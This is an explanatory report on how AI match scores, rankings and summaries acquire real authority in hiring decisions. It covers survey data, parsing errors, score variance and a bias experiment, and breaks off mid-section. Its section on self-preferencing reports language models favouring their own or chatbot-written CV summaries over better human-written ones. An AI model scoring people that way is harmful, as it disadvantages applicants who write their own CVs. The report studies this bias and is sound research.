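# How AI-generated scores, rankings and summaries acquire authority in hiring and promotion decisions

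## What AI produces in hiring, and what it means for an output to have authority

Employers that receive more applications than their staff can read have long used software to store and sort them. That software can now also score candidates against a job description, rank them, and summarize their CVs and interviews. Recruiters do some of the same work with general chatbots such as ChatGPT. A manager usually still makes the formal decision, but may be working from material that software has extracted, scored or condensed and a recruiter has then reworded. The signed offer doesn't show whether that material determined most of the decision or none of it.

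### Stages and people

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) divides hiring into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and offering. The hiring manager, who will supervise the new employee, usually decides what the job involves. Recruiters source candidates by advertising the job and waiting for applications, or by approaching people who have not applied. Some recruiters work in the employer's HR department and others work for an outside agency. In a small firm, the hiring manager may also do the recruiting.

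At the screening stage, the recruiter compares each application with the job requirements and decides who goes further. Those who pass meet interviewers, often from several teams or of increasing seniority, who assess their qualifications and "fit". The hiring manager then chooses who gets an offer.

The hiring manager is busiest at the beginning and end of the process, and the recruiter does most of the narrowing in between. A manager who picks one of four finalists has typically never seen the other applications. The employer records this process in an applicant tracking system, the software it uses to store applications and move candidates from stage to stage.

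### Four outputs

Software first parses an applicant's CV, which means turning its text into database fields such as job title, dates and skills. A recruiter can then search and filter thousands of CVs.

A match score is a number or grade for how well a candidate fits a job description. Dedicated products generate these scores, but recruiters can also improvise them with a chatbot. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues asks ChatGPT for a percentage match between a CV and a job description. A ranking puts the candidates for one job in order, commonly by score. The employer may also set a cut-off score and either reject candidates who fall below it or never look at their applications.

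A summary condenses a CV or an interview into a few lines. Software can arrange an interview summary under the headings of a rubric, which lists the criteria and levels interviewers use to rate candidates. The recruiter can then paste the result into the candidate's scorecard, the form that stores interviewers' ratings and comments. The source evidence is the CV itself, the recording or transcript, and any work sample. People want each of the four outputs because it is shorter than its source evidence and easier to compare across candidates, but it always leaves some of that evidence out.

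The output of one tool becomes the input to another. If the parser misses a job title, the candidate's match score and ranking may fall, and the ranking doesn't show why. Few employers could trace the fault. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) points out that the parser, scoring model and ranking algorithm often come from different vendors. The employer chooses and configures the products but cannot inspect the algorithms, while the vendors cannot see how their products behave once an employer has combined them. A parser that shows no bias on its own can contribute to discrimination when it feeds a particular ranking algorithm with a particular cut-off. The paper reviews literature and regulation and does not measure any employer's system, but the division of knowledge it describes follows from how employers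 buy this software.

AI also writes some hiring material before any candidate applies. A director of recruitment told Surati and colleagues that his team has Gemini, Google's chatbot, transcribe the conversation with the hiring manager about a job, and then uses AI to build the interview questions and rubrics, with little further work by hand. These determine what interviewers ask and what counts as a good answer, even though they don't assess any candidate themselves. Anyone who later scores or summarises a candidate "against the criteria" relies on them. The researchers call generative AI an "invisible architect" for this reason.

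### Authority

An output has authority to the extent that the decision would have been different without it, regardless of who signs off on it. This can vary from candidate to candidate. A high match score may have no authority when the recruiter already knew and wanted the candidate, but the same score could decide the outcome for someone the recruiter doesn't know.

An output's authority is separate from its accuracy. Recruiters may ignore an accurate score because they distrust the software, or follow an inaccurate one because they have 300 files to review in an afternoon. An employer can therefore have excellent evidence that high scorers do well in the job without knowing how much weight its recruiters give the score.

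How often a person agrees with the software is also a poor guide to the software's influence. Suppose a recruiter's yes-or-no choices match its recommendations on 90 files out of 100. If she had read the same files without the recommendations, her choices might have matched on 85 anyway. In that case, the recommendations changed between 5 and 25 of her decisions, and the 90% agreement rate doesn't narrow that range. An observer who didn't know the 85 figure couldn't tell whether the recommendations changed any decisions.

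The definition leaves unclear what "without it" means. It could mean that the recruiter reads every CV in full. With 400 applications, though, she would more likely read the first 50 and stop, and compared with that, software that ranks all 400 may well be better for the candidate who applied last. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions, so anyone who claims that a tool did or did not influence a decision should say which one they mean.

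An AI output's authority also depends on where in the process it is used. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, compare three arrangements, in which AI suggests and a human decides, AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, or AI decides alone. They described pairs of hypothetical hiring systems to 1,919 US job seekers and asked which they would rather face. Compared with AI deciding alone, a human decision after AI suggestions raised the probability that a respondent chose a system by 0.287, and a human decision after AI screening raised it by 0.257. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by about as much (0.285). Applicants evidently care whether a person decides. They distinguished only slightly between AI suggestions and AI screening, but that difference is the important one for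 anyone below the cut-off, because if nobody looks at the rejected files, the score has complete authority over them, however freely the hiring manager chooses among the rest.

Economists who study organisations distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. A hiring manager may have formal authority over every hire while the recruiter, or whoever set the cut-off, has real authority over which candidates the manager considers.

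Psychologists describe two ways an output can sway its reader. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other available evidence. Anchoring is the tendency for later judgements to stay close to a starting value. Someone who has seen "62% match" may read the whole CV carefully and still judge the candidate closer to lukewarm than someone who never saw the number. Making people open the CV counters automation bias, but it may not reduce anchoring, because they have already seen the number. An output can also gain authority as it moves from one person to another, because whoever passes on a conclusion tends to leave out the doubts about it (uncertainty absorption).

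The recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* mostly believed they were in charge. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" said one. Yet a recruiter who used an AI filter for first screening said she did not "have to necessarily double-check" whom it removed. Another could "almost blindly" send the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved on to interview. She still felt in control, because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it. She describes having formal authority, but does not say whether she would have chosen the same 15% herself.

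Surati and colleagues wrote to 560 people and interviewed 22 in the United States between September and December 2025, all of whom already used generative AI in hiring. The recruiters described their habits from memory. Their accounts are good evidence that some professionals skip checks while feeling in control, but they can't be used to measure how much authority any output had, because nobody observed the same recruiters making decisions without one.

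### How common the tools are

Published figures for AI use in hiring and HR range from about a quarter to nearly all of those surveyed. Much of the difference comes from whom the surveyors asked and what they counted.

The most useful survey series comes from the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), a US professional body for HR staff. It starts with *2024 Talent Trends* (2024) and continues with two surveys in 2025. Companies that sell to employers or job seekers report much higher AI use. *AI in Hiring 2025* (2025) comes from Insight Global, a staffing firm that also sells AI services, and *2025 Global Guide to AI in Hiring* (2025) comes from HireVue, which sells video interviews and assessments. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports the results of a survey of hiring managers for 2026 by Resume Genius, which makes CV-writing software.

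| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM, January 2024 | 2,366 US HR professionals | AI in support of HR activities | 26% |
| SHRM, February 2025 | 2,040 US HR professionals | AI in HR tasks | 43% |
| SHRM, December 2025 | 1,722 or 1,908 HR professionals (the report gives both numbers) | AI adopted in the HR function | 39% |
| Insight Global, October 2024 | 1,005 HR and talent executives at US organisations with 100 or more staff | AI "in some capacity" in hiring | 99% |
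| HireVue, 2025 | HR professionals, within a sample of over 4,000 HR leaders and employees | Weekly use of AI, general chatbots included | 72% |
| CPA Practice Advisor, on Resume Genius, 2026 | About 1,000 hiring managers | AI during recruitment | About 80% |

The fall from 43% to 39% probably reflects a change in SHRM's wording of the measure rather than a real decline. For recruiting alone, SHRM found 27% of organisations using AI in December 2025. Its report from earlier that year gives 51%, which cannot be a share of all organisations because only 43% used AI anywhere in HR. If it is a share of that 43%, about 22% of all organisations used AI for recruiting.

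SHRM also broke the December answers down by task, and these figures are the closest match to the four outputs. Among HR professionals, 16% used AI to read applications and rank candidates, 11% used matching engines that score fit, and 7% used it to transcribe and summarise interviews. Earlier in the process, 20% used AI to write job descriptions and 10% to build interview guides with rubrics. Respondents rated the risk of ranking as average and that of interview summaries as low. SHRM explains the low rating partly by saying that the notes "support human evaluation", which assumes that real authority stays with the human.

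Large organisations are more likely than small ones to use AI in HR. In the same month, SHRM found it in the HR functions of 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees and 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers presumably handle more applications each, so the share of applicants who encounter these tools is likely higher than the share of employers who use them.

Insight Global's 99% counts anyone who uses AI in some capacity, and its list of uses includes scheduling interviews (75%), cybersecurity training (57%) and IT setup (55%). But 92% of the same respondents said they used AI to screen CVs or pre-screen interviews, so the loose definition doesn't fully explain the high figure. Leaving out the smallest firms doesn't fully explain it either, since SHRM's figure for the very largest firms is 60%. The rest of the gap must come from who joined the online sample and how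 they understood the questions. The definition explains more of HireVue's result, since 61% of its HR respondents used ChatGPT at work, for any purpose, but only 35% named CV screening as a use of AI in hiring. A vendor can also get a low number by asking a stricter question. Chain Store Age reported that Avature, which sells recruiting software, found that only 11% of HR leaders had integrated AI into core HR processes.

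SHRM's figures are the best of these, but they may still be too low. The association does not weight its panel to match the national mix of employers, and an HR manager may not know that a recruiter pastes CVs into ChatGPT. Many respondents may also not think of an old keyword filter as AI. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 survey of American, British and German executives in which over nine in ten of those whose companies had recruitment software said that it filtered or ranked applicants. Whether such a filter counts as AI makes little difference to the question of authority.

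Fully automatic decisions seem to be rare, at least by employers' own account. In the Resume Genius survey, 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. But these managers were reporting on their own oversight, and the recruiters quoted above would probably have said that a human reviews everything.

### The path of one file

A handover is any point at which an output passes to another person or system. A single file, in an employer that uses all four outputs, goes through these:

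1. The candidate submits a CV, and parsing software turns it into fields in the applicant tracking system.
2. Scoring software compares the fields with the job description, produces a match score and places the candidate in a ranking, above or below the cut-off.
3. The recruiter looks at the ranking, opens some of the files and chooses whom to interview.
4. Software summarises the CV and the interview, and the recruiter copies the summary, edited or not, into the scorecard.
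5. The recruiter presents a few candidates to the hiring manager, in writing or in conversation.
6. The hiring manager compares them, chooses one and formally makes the decision.
7. Once the candidate is an employee, a new file begins to fill with ratings and summaries, and a manager or committee later uses it to decide on promotion.

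## Turning a CV into fields, a score and a rank

The ranked list a recruiter sees is the result of several steps, beginning with the choice of criteria. Each step leaves out some information, and later steps work only with what remains.

### Writing the criteria

A hiring manager usually knows more about a job than the advert includes. She may particularly want someone who can calm an angry client, or she may be willing to waive the degree requirement. None of this affects the score unless somebody builds it into the scoring criteria.

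Software can now draft the screening criteria. Erin Bortz manages corporate recruiting at Huntress, a cybersecurity company that uses an AI tool to review applicants. In IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates*, she describes checking whether the keywords such a tool suggests from a job description are "the right signals". For a marketing job, she might add technical search-engine optimisation, then look again at which candidates the tool returns.

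The level of detail in the scoring criteria also matters. Talenteria's *Annex A* (2026), the software vendor's reply to questions from the campaign group Privacy International, describes an older version of its product that scored candidates by default on broad headings such as work experience, skills and education. The current version extracts specific requirements from the job description, such as a particular technology or certificate. Recruiters can check specific requirements against a CV more easily, but these requirements may also count against someone who learned the same skill on a rival technology.

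The recruiter can normally read the list of criteria and change it. It is often harder to find out how much each one counts.

### Parsing the CV

A PDF stores pieces of text with their positions on the page, and not always in the order a person would read them. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a parser that Alibaba uses in its own HR system. The parser collects the stored text, runs character recognition on any images, and works out the reading order. About 20% of the CVs in the study had columns or sidebars that break the usual top-to-bottom order.

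Software that fails to detect a page's columns reads straight across them. *ParseBench* (2026), a benchmark for document parsers, includes a three-column page from the US Federal Register. One commercial product merged the unrelated top lines of all three columns into a single row. On a CV, the same mistake could attach one employer's dates to another employer's job title.

Once the text is in order, a language model sorts it into fields. Alibaba's parser makes separate requests for contact details, work history and education. For long passages, such as what a candidate did in a job, the model returns only line numbers, and the software copies those lines from the CV, because a model that retypes a passage may paraphrase it or make things up. The parser also deletes any job whose employer and title it can't find in the original.

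Zhu and colleagues compared their parser with a commercial one, Bello, and with Claude 4 working on plain extracted text. The test used 100 real CVs from Alibaba. The figures are the share of fields each system got right, among the entries that it had found at all:

| Type of field | Bello | Claude 4 on plain text | Alibaba's parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 92.1% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Employers, schools, job titles and similar | 88.5% | 93.7% | 95.6% |
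| Long descriptions | 54.0% | 58.2% | 88.0% |

The researchers were testing their own system, which they had trained on CVs from the same source, so its lead probably overstates how much better it is. A long description counted as right only if it was almost identical to the original, so many of the descriptions Bello got wrong may still have contained most of the text. Still, all three systems did worst on the descriptions, where a candidate with an unusual job title would explain why she is suitable.

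The recruiter sees a tidy profile, usually with the original CV attached. If a field is empty, she has to open the CV to find out whether the candidate left the information out or the parser missed it.

### Comparing the CV with the job

The oldest method is a keyword rule. A recruiter might search for *(Python OR Java) AND "team lead" NOT intern*, which returns every CV that contains either language and the phrase "team lead" but not the word "intern". The search leaves out good candidates who wrote "managed four developers" instead. But the recruiter can work out why someone is missing, change one term and see how the results change.

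Communications of the ACM's *Boolean Clashes* contrasts this with AI search, which interprets the query instead of applying it literally. In its illustration, a recruiter who needs someone based in New York City for tax reasons might get top results from Hoboken, which is nearby but in New Jersey. The same query a few hours later might return people in the Hudson Valley. Recruiters can't change one keyword and learn what it did, because the system may also have changed how it interprets the others. Some respond by running many different searches, saving all the results in a spreadsheet and reading through them by hand.

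Software can also score CVs by their keywords. A common formula, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a term appears in a CV by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of CVs and *n* is the number that contain the term. Suppose that, of 400 CVs, 4 mention Kubernetes (a tool for running software on many servers) and 380 mention communication. One mention of Kubernetes is then worth log(100), or about 4.6, and one mention of communication is worth about 0.05. A recruiter could check this arithmetic by hand. A mention of Kubernetes counts the same whether the candidate ran it for five years or attended a talk about it.

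Another method compares meanings. A model converts the CV and the job description into two long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software treats each list as an arrow, and the usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, **a·b** / (|**a**||**b**|), which is 1 when they point the same way. "Ran a hospital ward" can match "clinical staff management" even though the phrases share no words. But the individual numbers in the lists don't correspond to criteria, so the result doesn't show which part of a CV made its score 0.81 rather than 0.78.

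The newest tools give a language model the rubric and the CV and ask it for a score. The model can take context into account and write out reasons. It generates both the score and the reasons as text, often with some randomness, so the reasons may read well without being what produced the score.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested keyword formulas and language models on the same CVs. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, deliberately made some stronger than others, and wrote each candidate's CV in five ways. One version was a plain list of bullet points. The others added padding, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose as a chatbot would, or imitated a bad file conversion. Automatic checks removed versions that changed the facts. Each system scored every CV separately, and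 the researchers compared the candidates in pairs.

The best language model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs. TF-IDF and a similar keyword formula did so in just under 50%. But when only the presentation of the CVs changed, Llama's ranking of a pair changed 30% of the time, and the other language models' rankings changed between 29% and 46% of the time. The keyword formulas' rankings changed about 5% of the time, partly because the rewritten CVs kept many of the key phrases by design.

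These rates count ties that became gaps as well as candidates who swapped places, and some pairs were equally qualified by design, so full reversals must be rarer than the headline figures suggest. The models were also small and free, and the CVs were synthetic. The experiment does establish that one system can be better than another at picking the stronger candidate and also more easily swayed by formatting. Accuracy also depended on how the software formatted its instructions, a setting no recruiter would see. Llama picked the stronger candidate in only 62% of pairs until the researchers put the prompt in the chat format the model was trained on.

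Stable scores don't show that a tool can assess candidates. A tool that gives everyone 80% will pass any test of consistency and many tests of bias. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several of those that looked relatively unbiased couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience.

### Identical CVs, different scores

In January and February 2026, Privacy International tried two commercial products, Talenteria and the applicant tracking system Manatal, as an employer would. Its *Humanless Resources?* reports the results.

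Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the method. Staff opened free trial accounts and posted ten identical adverts for a Legal Officer and ten for a Technologist, using text from the organisation's past vacancies. For each role, one staff member wrote a basic, truthful CV and sent a copy to each of the ten adverts. They then sent all ten copies to a single advert. Finally, they repeated the first exercise with CVs that ChatGPT had written from their job history and the text of the advert.

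On Talenteria, the ten copies of the Legal Officer's own CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the ten copies of the Technologist's scored between 1.9 and 3.3. Scores also varied when all the copies went to the same advert, so the adverts weren't the cause. Manatal gave eight of the ten copies of the Technologist's own CV the same score, 28%, but its scores for identical copies of the ChatGPT-written version ranged from 55% to 78%. Talenteria was more consistent on the ChatGPT CVs. Its scores for the Legal Officer's copies differed by at most 0.44 points, and all the Technologist's copies scored 4.57 except one, which scored 4.4.

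The ChatGPT versions scored higher on both products, even though they were unfinished. The Technologist's education section read "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]", and neither ChatGPT CV named the candidate's actual employers or universities. The largest gap Privacy International reported, 3.67 points on Talenteria, is between the best ChatGPT score and the worst human one, so it exaggerates the usual difference. But even the Technologist's lowest ChatGPT score on Talenteria (4.4) was well above the highest score for the real CV (3.3).

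Talenteria says that a CV closely tailored to a job description contains more matching terms, and that its product doesn't deliberately favour AI writing. This explanation is probably right, but it also means the score rewarded repeating the advert more than naming an employer.

The testers also tried Talenteria's knockout questions, which can disqualify a candidate outright. One asked which coding languages the candidate knew, and the testers entered "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. The candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, along with an AI coding tool, and got one star out of four and "No match". The stated reasons were that Java and C# were missing and that some of the languages weren't on the list. Privacy International argues that a technical recruiter would know how easily a programmer moves between languages. A simpler problem is that the expected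 answer doesn't specify whether the candidate needs all five languages or any of them. A keyword search would have forced the recruiter to choose between AND and OR. Talenteria replied that these questions are meant for strict requirements such as a work permit or a licence, but the testers found no such guidance on the page where they set up the questions.

Both products came with written explanations, which were of limited help. According to Talenteria's summary of one Legal Officer copy, the candidate had under three years of relevant experience against a threshold of seven and lacked depth in human rights work. The score was 7 out of 10. A recruiter could check the years of experience against the CV but couldn't tell how the criticisms led to a 7. On Manatal, the testers added the six official languages of the United Nations to a Legal Officer job as a language requirement. The candidate's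 score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. Perhaps the software counted English because the CV was written in it, but it gave no reason for the change.

Talenteria's automated video interview showed the same kind of variation. The testers read out scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the Legal Officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. The interviewing bot sometimes repeated a question or stalled, so the sessions weren't identical.

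This was a small test of two products on free trials, with ten copies of each CV. Manatal described its AI features as a beta version and did not reply to the findings. Talenteria replied that it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family, changed how it scores, and begun letting recruiters override the match score. It added that qualified human reviewers may weigh the same CV differently. The results show that a product on sale in early 2026 could report a score to two decimal places when an identical copy of the CV might score more than a point and a half higher or lower. An employer can't infer from this test how either product behaves now, or how common the problem is across the market.

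Replacing the model doesn't necessarily solve this, and it introduces another kind of inconsistency. Talenteria releases a new version about once a month. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), which describes a CV-screening system, compared three OpenAI models as judges and found that they disagreed on the final verdict for 39% of CVs. GPT-5.1 also gave higher average scores than its successor, GPT-5.2. If an employer switched from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 halfway through a vacancy and kept the same cut-off, later applicants would find it harder to pass.

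### When a language model wrote the CV

Matching terms may not be the only reason ChatGPT's CVs did well. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models favour their own writing. They removed the opening summary from 2,245 real CVs written before chatbots were common, and had a model write a new one from the rest of each CV. They then showed the same model both summaries and asked which was stronger. They included no job description, so the model's summary couldn't win by repeating the advert.

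The larger models chose their own summaries far more often than the other version. The researchers define bias as the probability that a model picks its own version minus the probability that it picks the other. After they adjusted for measurable differences in the writing, such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models' bias was between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o had the highest bias, at 82%, which means it would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100.

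A model's summary might be better written in ways that such adjustments miss. To check, the researchers asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs without knowing which summary the model had written. All three models in this part of the study consistently chose their own summary even when people thought the human-written one was better. That is fairly strong evidence of bias, although 18 people judging 30 pairs each is a small panel.

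"Self-preference" may be a slightly inaccurate name for this bias, because GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. A general preference for chatbot prose would explain some of the results as well as a model recognising its own style would. Either way, an applicant who writes her own CV is at much the same disadvantage.

The researchers also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained human-written and model-written versions of five candidates' CVs, and the model chose four of the ten. Model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest gaps in fields like sales and accounting. Real candidates don't compete against rewritten versions of their own CVs, and many tools score one CV at a time, so the simulation is better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size. The models also date from around 2024.

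Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. The researchers also had each model vote alongside two much smaller ones that showed little self-preference, which brought GPT-4o's bias down to 30%. This is a weaker fix than it looks, because two coin tosses in place of the small models would have halved the bias to 41% by outvoting GPT-4o at random. An employer who copied the method could end up with scores that are less biased but also less useful for telling candidates apart.

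Privacy International's test can't separate this bias from keyword matching, because its ChatGPT CVs used wording from the advert and Talenteria was using OpenAI's models to score them. Both effects probably affected the scores.

### Sorting, and applying a cut-off

Sorting turns scores into ranks, and a rank doesn't show how far apart two candidates are. The top three might have scored 9.10, 9.09 and 6.20, but the list shows only first, second and third. If the ten copies of the Legal Officer's CV had applied for one job, the software would have listed the same person from first to tenth. Sorting also hides ties. Manatal gave eight Technologist copies 28%, but a list has to put them in some order, perhaps by application date or surname.

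This matters because few recruiters reach the bottom of the list. The average job opening drew about 242 applications in 2025, according to figures from the hiring platform Greenhouse cited by IT Brew. Bortz gets between 600 and more than 2,000 per role. A recruiter who can still see the scores can at least notice when the 20th and 60th candidates are half a point apart. That gap is smaller than the spread between identical copies on Talenteria, so it is a poor reason to read one file and not the other.

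A cut-off removes candidates from consideration. In the second part of its test, Privacy International set a rule on Talenteria that would reject candidates with scores from 0 to 6, interview those from 6 to 9 and send those from 9 to 10 to an "offer" folder. Two of the ten identical Legal Officer copies scored below 6, in the rejection range.

Suppose 100 equally good people apply, and each has the same chance of falling below the cut-off as those ten copies did. The rule would reject about 20 and send the other 80 to interview. The recruiter would see a lower score for each person rejected and could not tell from the screen that the two groups were equally good. Ten copies are too few to estimate the rejection rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. But the rule would treat equal applicants equally only if that rate were close to zero.

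The variation matters more the closer a candidate is to the cut-off. The Technologist's scores varied too, but all were so far below 6 that it made no difference. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that most candidates get the same result every time, even though the result is close to random for those near the cut-off.

An employer could score borderline CVs several times and average the scores. If the variation is random, averaging four runs halves it. Averaging doesn't correct a job title the parser missed or a bias toward chatbot prose, because every run repeats the same mistake.

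In Privacy International's test, the software didn't apply the rule as written. It left both low-scoring Legal Officer copies uncategorised, along with one that had scored 7. It rejected two Technologist copies that had scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. So the 20 rejections are what the rule would have produced if it had worked. An employer who never opened the folders wouldn't have noticed the unequal treatment or the malfunction.

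A rejected file usually stays in the system, where the recruiter can open it, but the cut-off is there so that she doesn't have to. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, looked at how employers automate recruitment. Its *Key findings* reports a tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement, which was most noticeable when employers rejected candidates. In a 2026 Greenhouse survey, also cited by IT Brew, only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people.

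### When many employers use the same vendor

Someone who narrowly misses one employer's cut-off can apply elsewhere, but the next employer may use the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens then, using records of about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

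Pymetrics scored applicants on short online games rather than CVs. The games measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Following the company's own practice, the researchers counted scores below 0.5 as "do not recommend", which covered 41.8% of applications on average. Some clients saw the results as red, yellow and green, and others saw five tiers, which can make applicants with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 look like different kinds of candidate.

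If employers judged applicants independently, someone who applied to several jobs would rarely fail at all of them. If every job had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to four jobs would fail at all four, and about 1 in 6,000 of those who applied to ten would fail at all ten. The researchers found that 10% and 4% did. They also calculated the rate expected by chance using each job's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate was higher at every number of applications.

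Most of the games were the same for every employer, and the company reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect someone's applications for most of a year. In some cases employers also shared a model, so anyone who applied to more than one of them would get the same score each time.

Some applicants may also be rejected repeatedly because they are less suited to most of these jobs, in which case good employers working separately would reject them repeatedly too. Bommasani and colleagues can't rule this out because they had no measure of how good the applicants were. They compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections followed the pattern expected by chance. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experiment's CVs were designed to be about equally appealing,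 which removed the differences that would lead separate employers to agree.

In a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants would have to apply to 25 jobs like those they had already tried to bring their risk of failing at all of them below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 jobs if the decisions were independent.

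The same data show how an overall average can hide unequal treatment in individual jobs. US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all jobs, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio well above the four-fifths threshold. But when each position was tested separately, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black candidates.

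The researchers don't know what employers did with the recommendations, so they treat "do not recommend" as a rejection because each job drew about 2,400 applications on average, too many for anyone to read. That assumption is reasonable for jobs with this many applications but less so for a small employer. They cite earlier work with fewer applications, in which candidates ranked in the bottom half were still shortlisted 18% to 31% of the time.

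Some philosophers doubt that sharing a vendor does much harm overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people end up without a job, though it probably changes which people do. The hiring model behind this argument assumes that each firm takes the best candidate still available, so someone turned down by one firm can be hired by another once higher-ranked candidates have found jobs. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, however, an applicant who scores 0.45 stays rejected no matter how many stronger candidates have gone elsewhere, unless the employer lowers the cut-off or somebody reviews the application.

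## Choosing whom to interview with an AI recommendation in view

A recruiter working through the candidates above the cut-off usually sees the software's recommendation before forming her own opinion. The recommendation may be a score beside the candidate's name, a tick, or a place near the top of the list. She is free to disagree with it. Researchers need to know whom she would have chosen without it to measure how much it affects her, and applicant tracking systems rarely record that.

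### Measuring the influence of a recommendation

Psychologists who study advice use a measure called weight on advice. A person rates something, sees someone else's rating, and then rates it again:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a recruiter reads a CV and gives it 5 out of 10. The software gives it 8, and she changes her rating to 6.5. She has moved 1.5 of the 3 points between her rating and the software's, so the weight she gave its advice is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. At 0.5, half of any random variation in the software's score ends up in her rating.

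The formula doesn't work in every case. If the software had also given a 5, the denominator would be zero and the weight couldn't be calculated, although the agreement might have made her much more confident. Small gaps between the first rating and the software's score are also a problem. If the software's score is 8, moving from 7 to 8 counts as a weight of 1, the same as moving from 2 to 8. People also change their minds on a second reading without any advice, so a careful study includes a group who rate everything twice and never see the software's scores.

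The main practical difficulty is that a study needs an initial rating, which most recruiters never give because the score is already on the screen. Asking for one can also serve as a safeguard, but it may change what the rating is meant to measure, since someone who has written down a 5 may feel she has to defend it. The same score could therefore influence recruiters more in ordinary use than in the study.

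Screening usually ends in a yes or a no, and a recruiter who never sees the software's recommendations may still agree with most of them. Suppose she and the software each make the right call on 80% of candidates, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 64% of candidates and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. If each is right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82%.

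Agreement is even harder to interpret when the software learns from its user. Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, interviewed a recruiter who had trained his search tool by "liking" the candidates he preferred. After he liked several people from Google, he said, the tool "stopped giving me anyone else but Googlers". He presumably came to agree with the tool more often, but only because it had adapted to his preferences.

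Researchers can find out what recruiters would choose unaided by hiding the AI recommendations from some recruiters, chosen at random, or by having the same recruiters choose both with and without the recommendations.

### An experiment with racially biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had the same people do both. They recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for online studies, and asked them to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Eight were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, and eight poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. After exclusions, they analysed 1,526 scenarios from 528 people.

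In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and pick three candidates to interview. Two CVs belonged to white men and two to men from one other group, which was Asian, Black or Hispanic depending on the participant. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled race. ChatGPT had written the work histories, and the researchers used those a separate panel had rated most alike in quality. The fifth CV was written for a different occupation, and the researchers dropped scenarios in which the participant picked it, because that suggested the participant wasn't paying attention.

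Everyone did four scenarios. The first had no recommendations. In the other three, which came in random order, participants saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had set themselves:

- A neutral AI recommended one white candidate and one from the other group.
- A moderately biased AI favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models had when they ranked CVs, which was between 61% and 84% of the time depending on the groups and the type of job. For some participants the researchers reversed these rates.
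- A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. It either followed the stereotype (white men for the well-paid jobs, the others for the poorly paid ones) or reversed it.

Anyone who picks three of the four qualified candidates must take two from one group and one from the other. The researchers recorded which group got two places. Someone who ignored the AI and picked at random would give white candidates the majority half the time. They would also pick both of the severely biased AI's candidates half the time, so 50% agreement with that AI is the rate expected if it had no influence.

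These are the estimated chances that a participant gave white candidates the majority:

| AI recommendation | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 25% | 23% |
| White candidates only | 90% | 85% |
| The other group only | 9% | 14% |

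For the well-paid jobs, participants followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time, whichever direction the bias ran. The comparable figure without AI was 49%, so the recommendations must have changed the result in at least 40 of every 100 scenarios.

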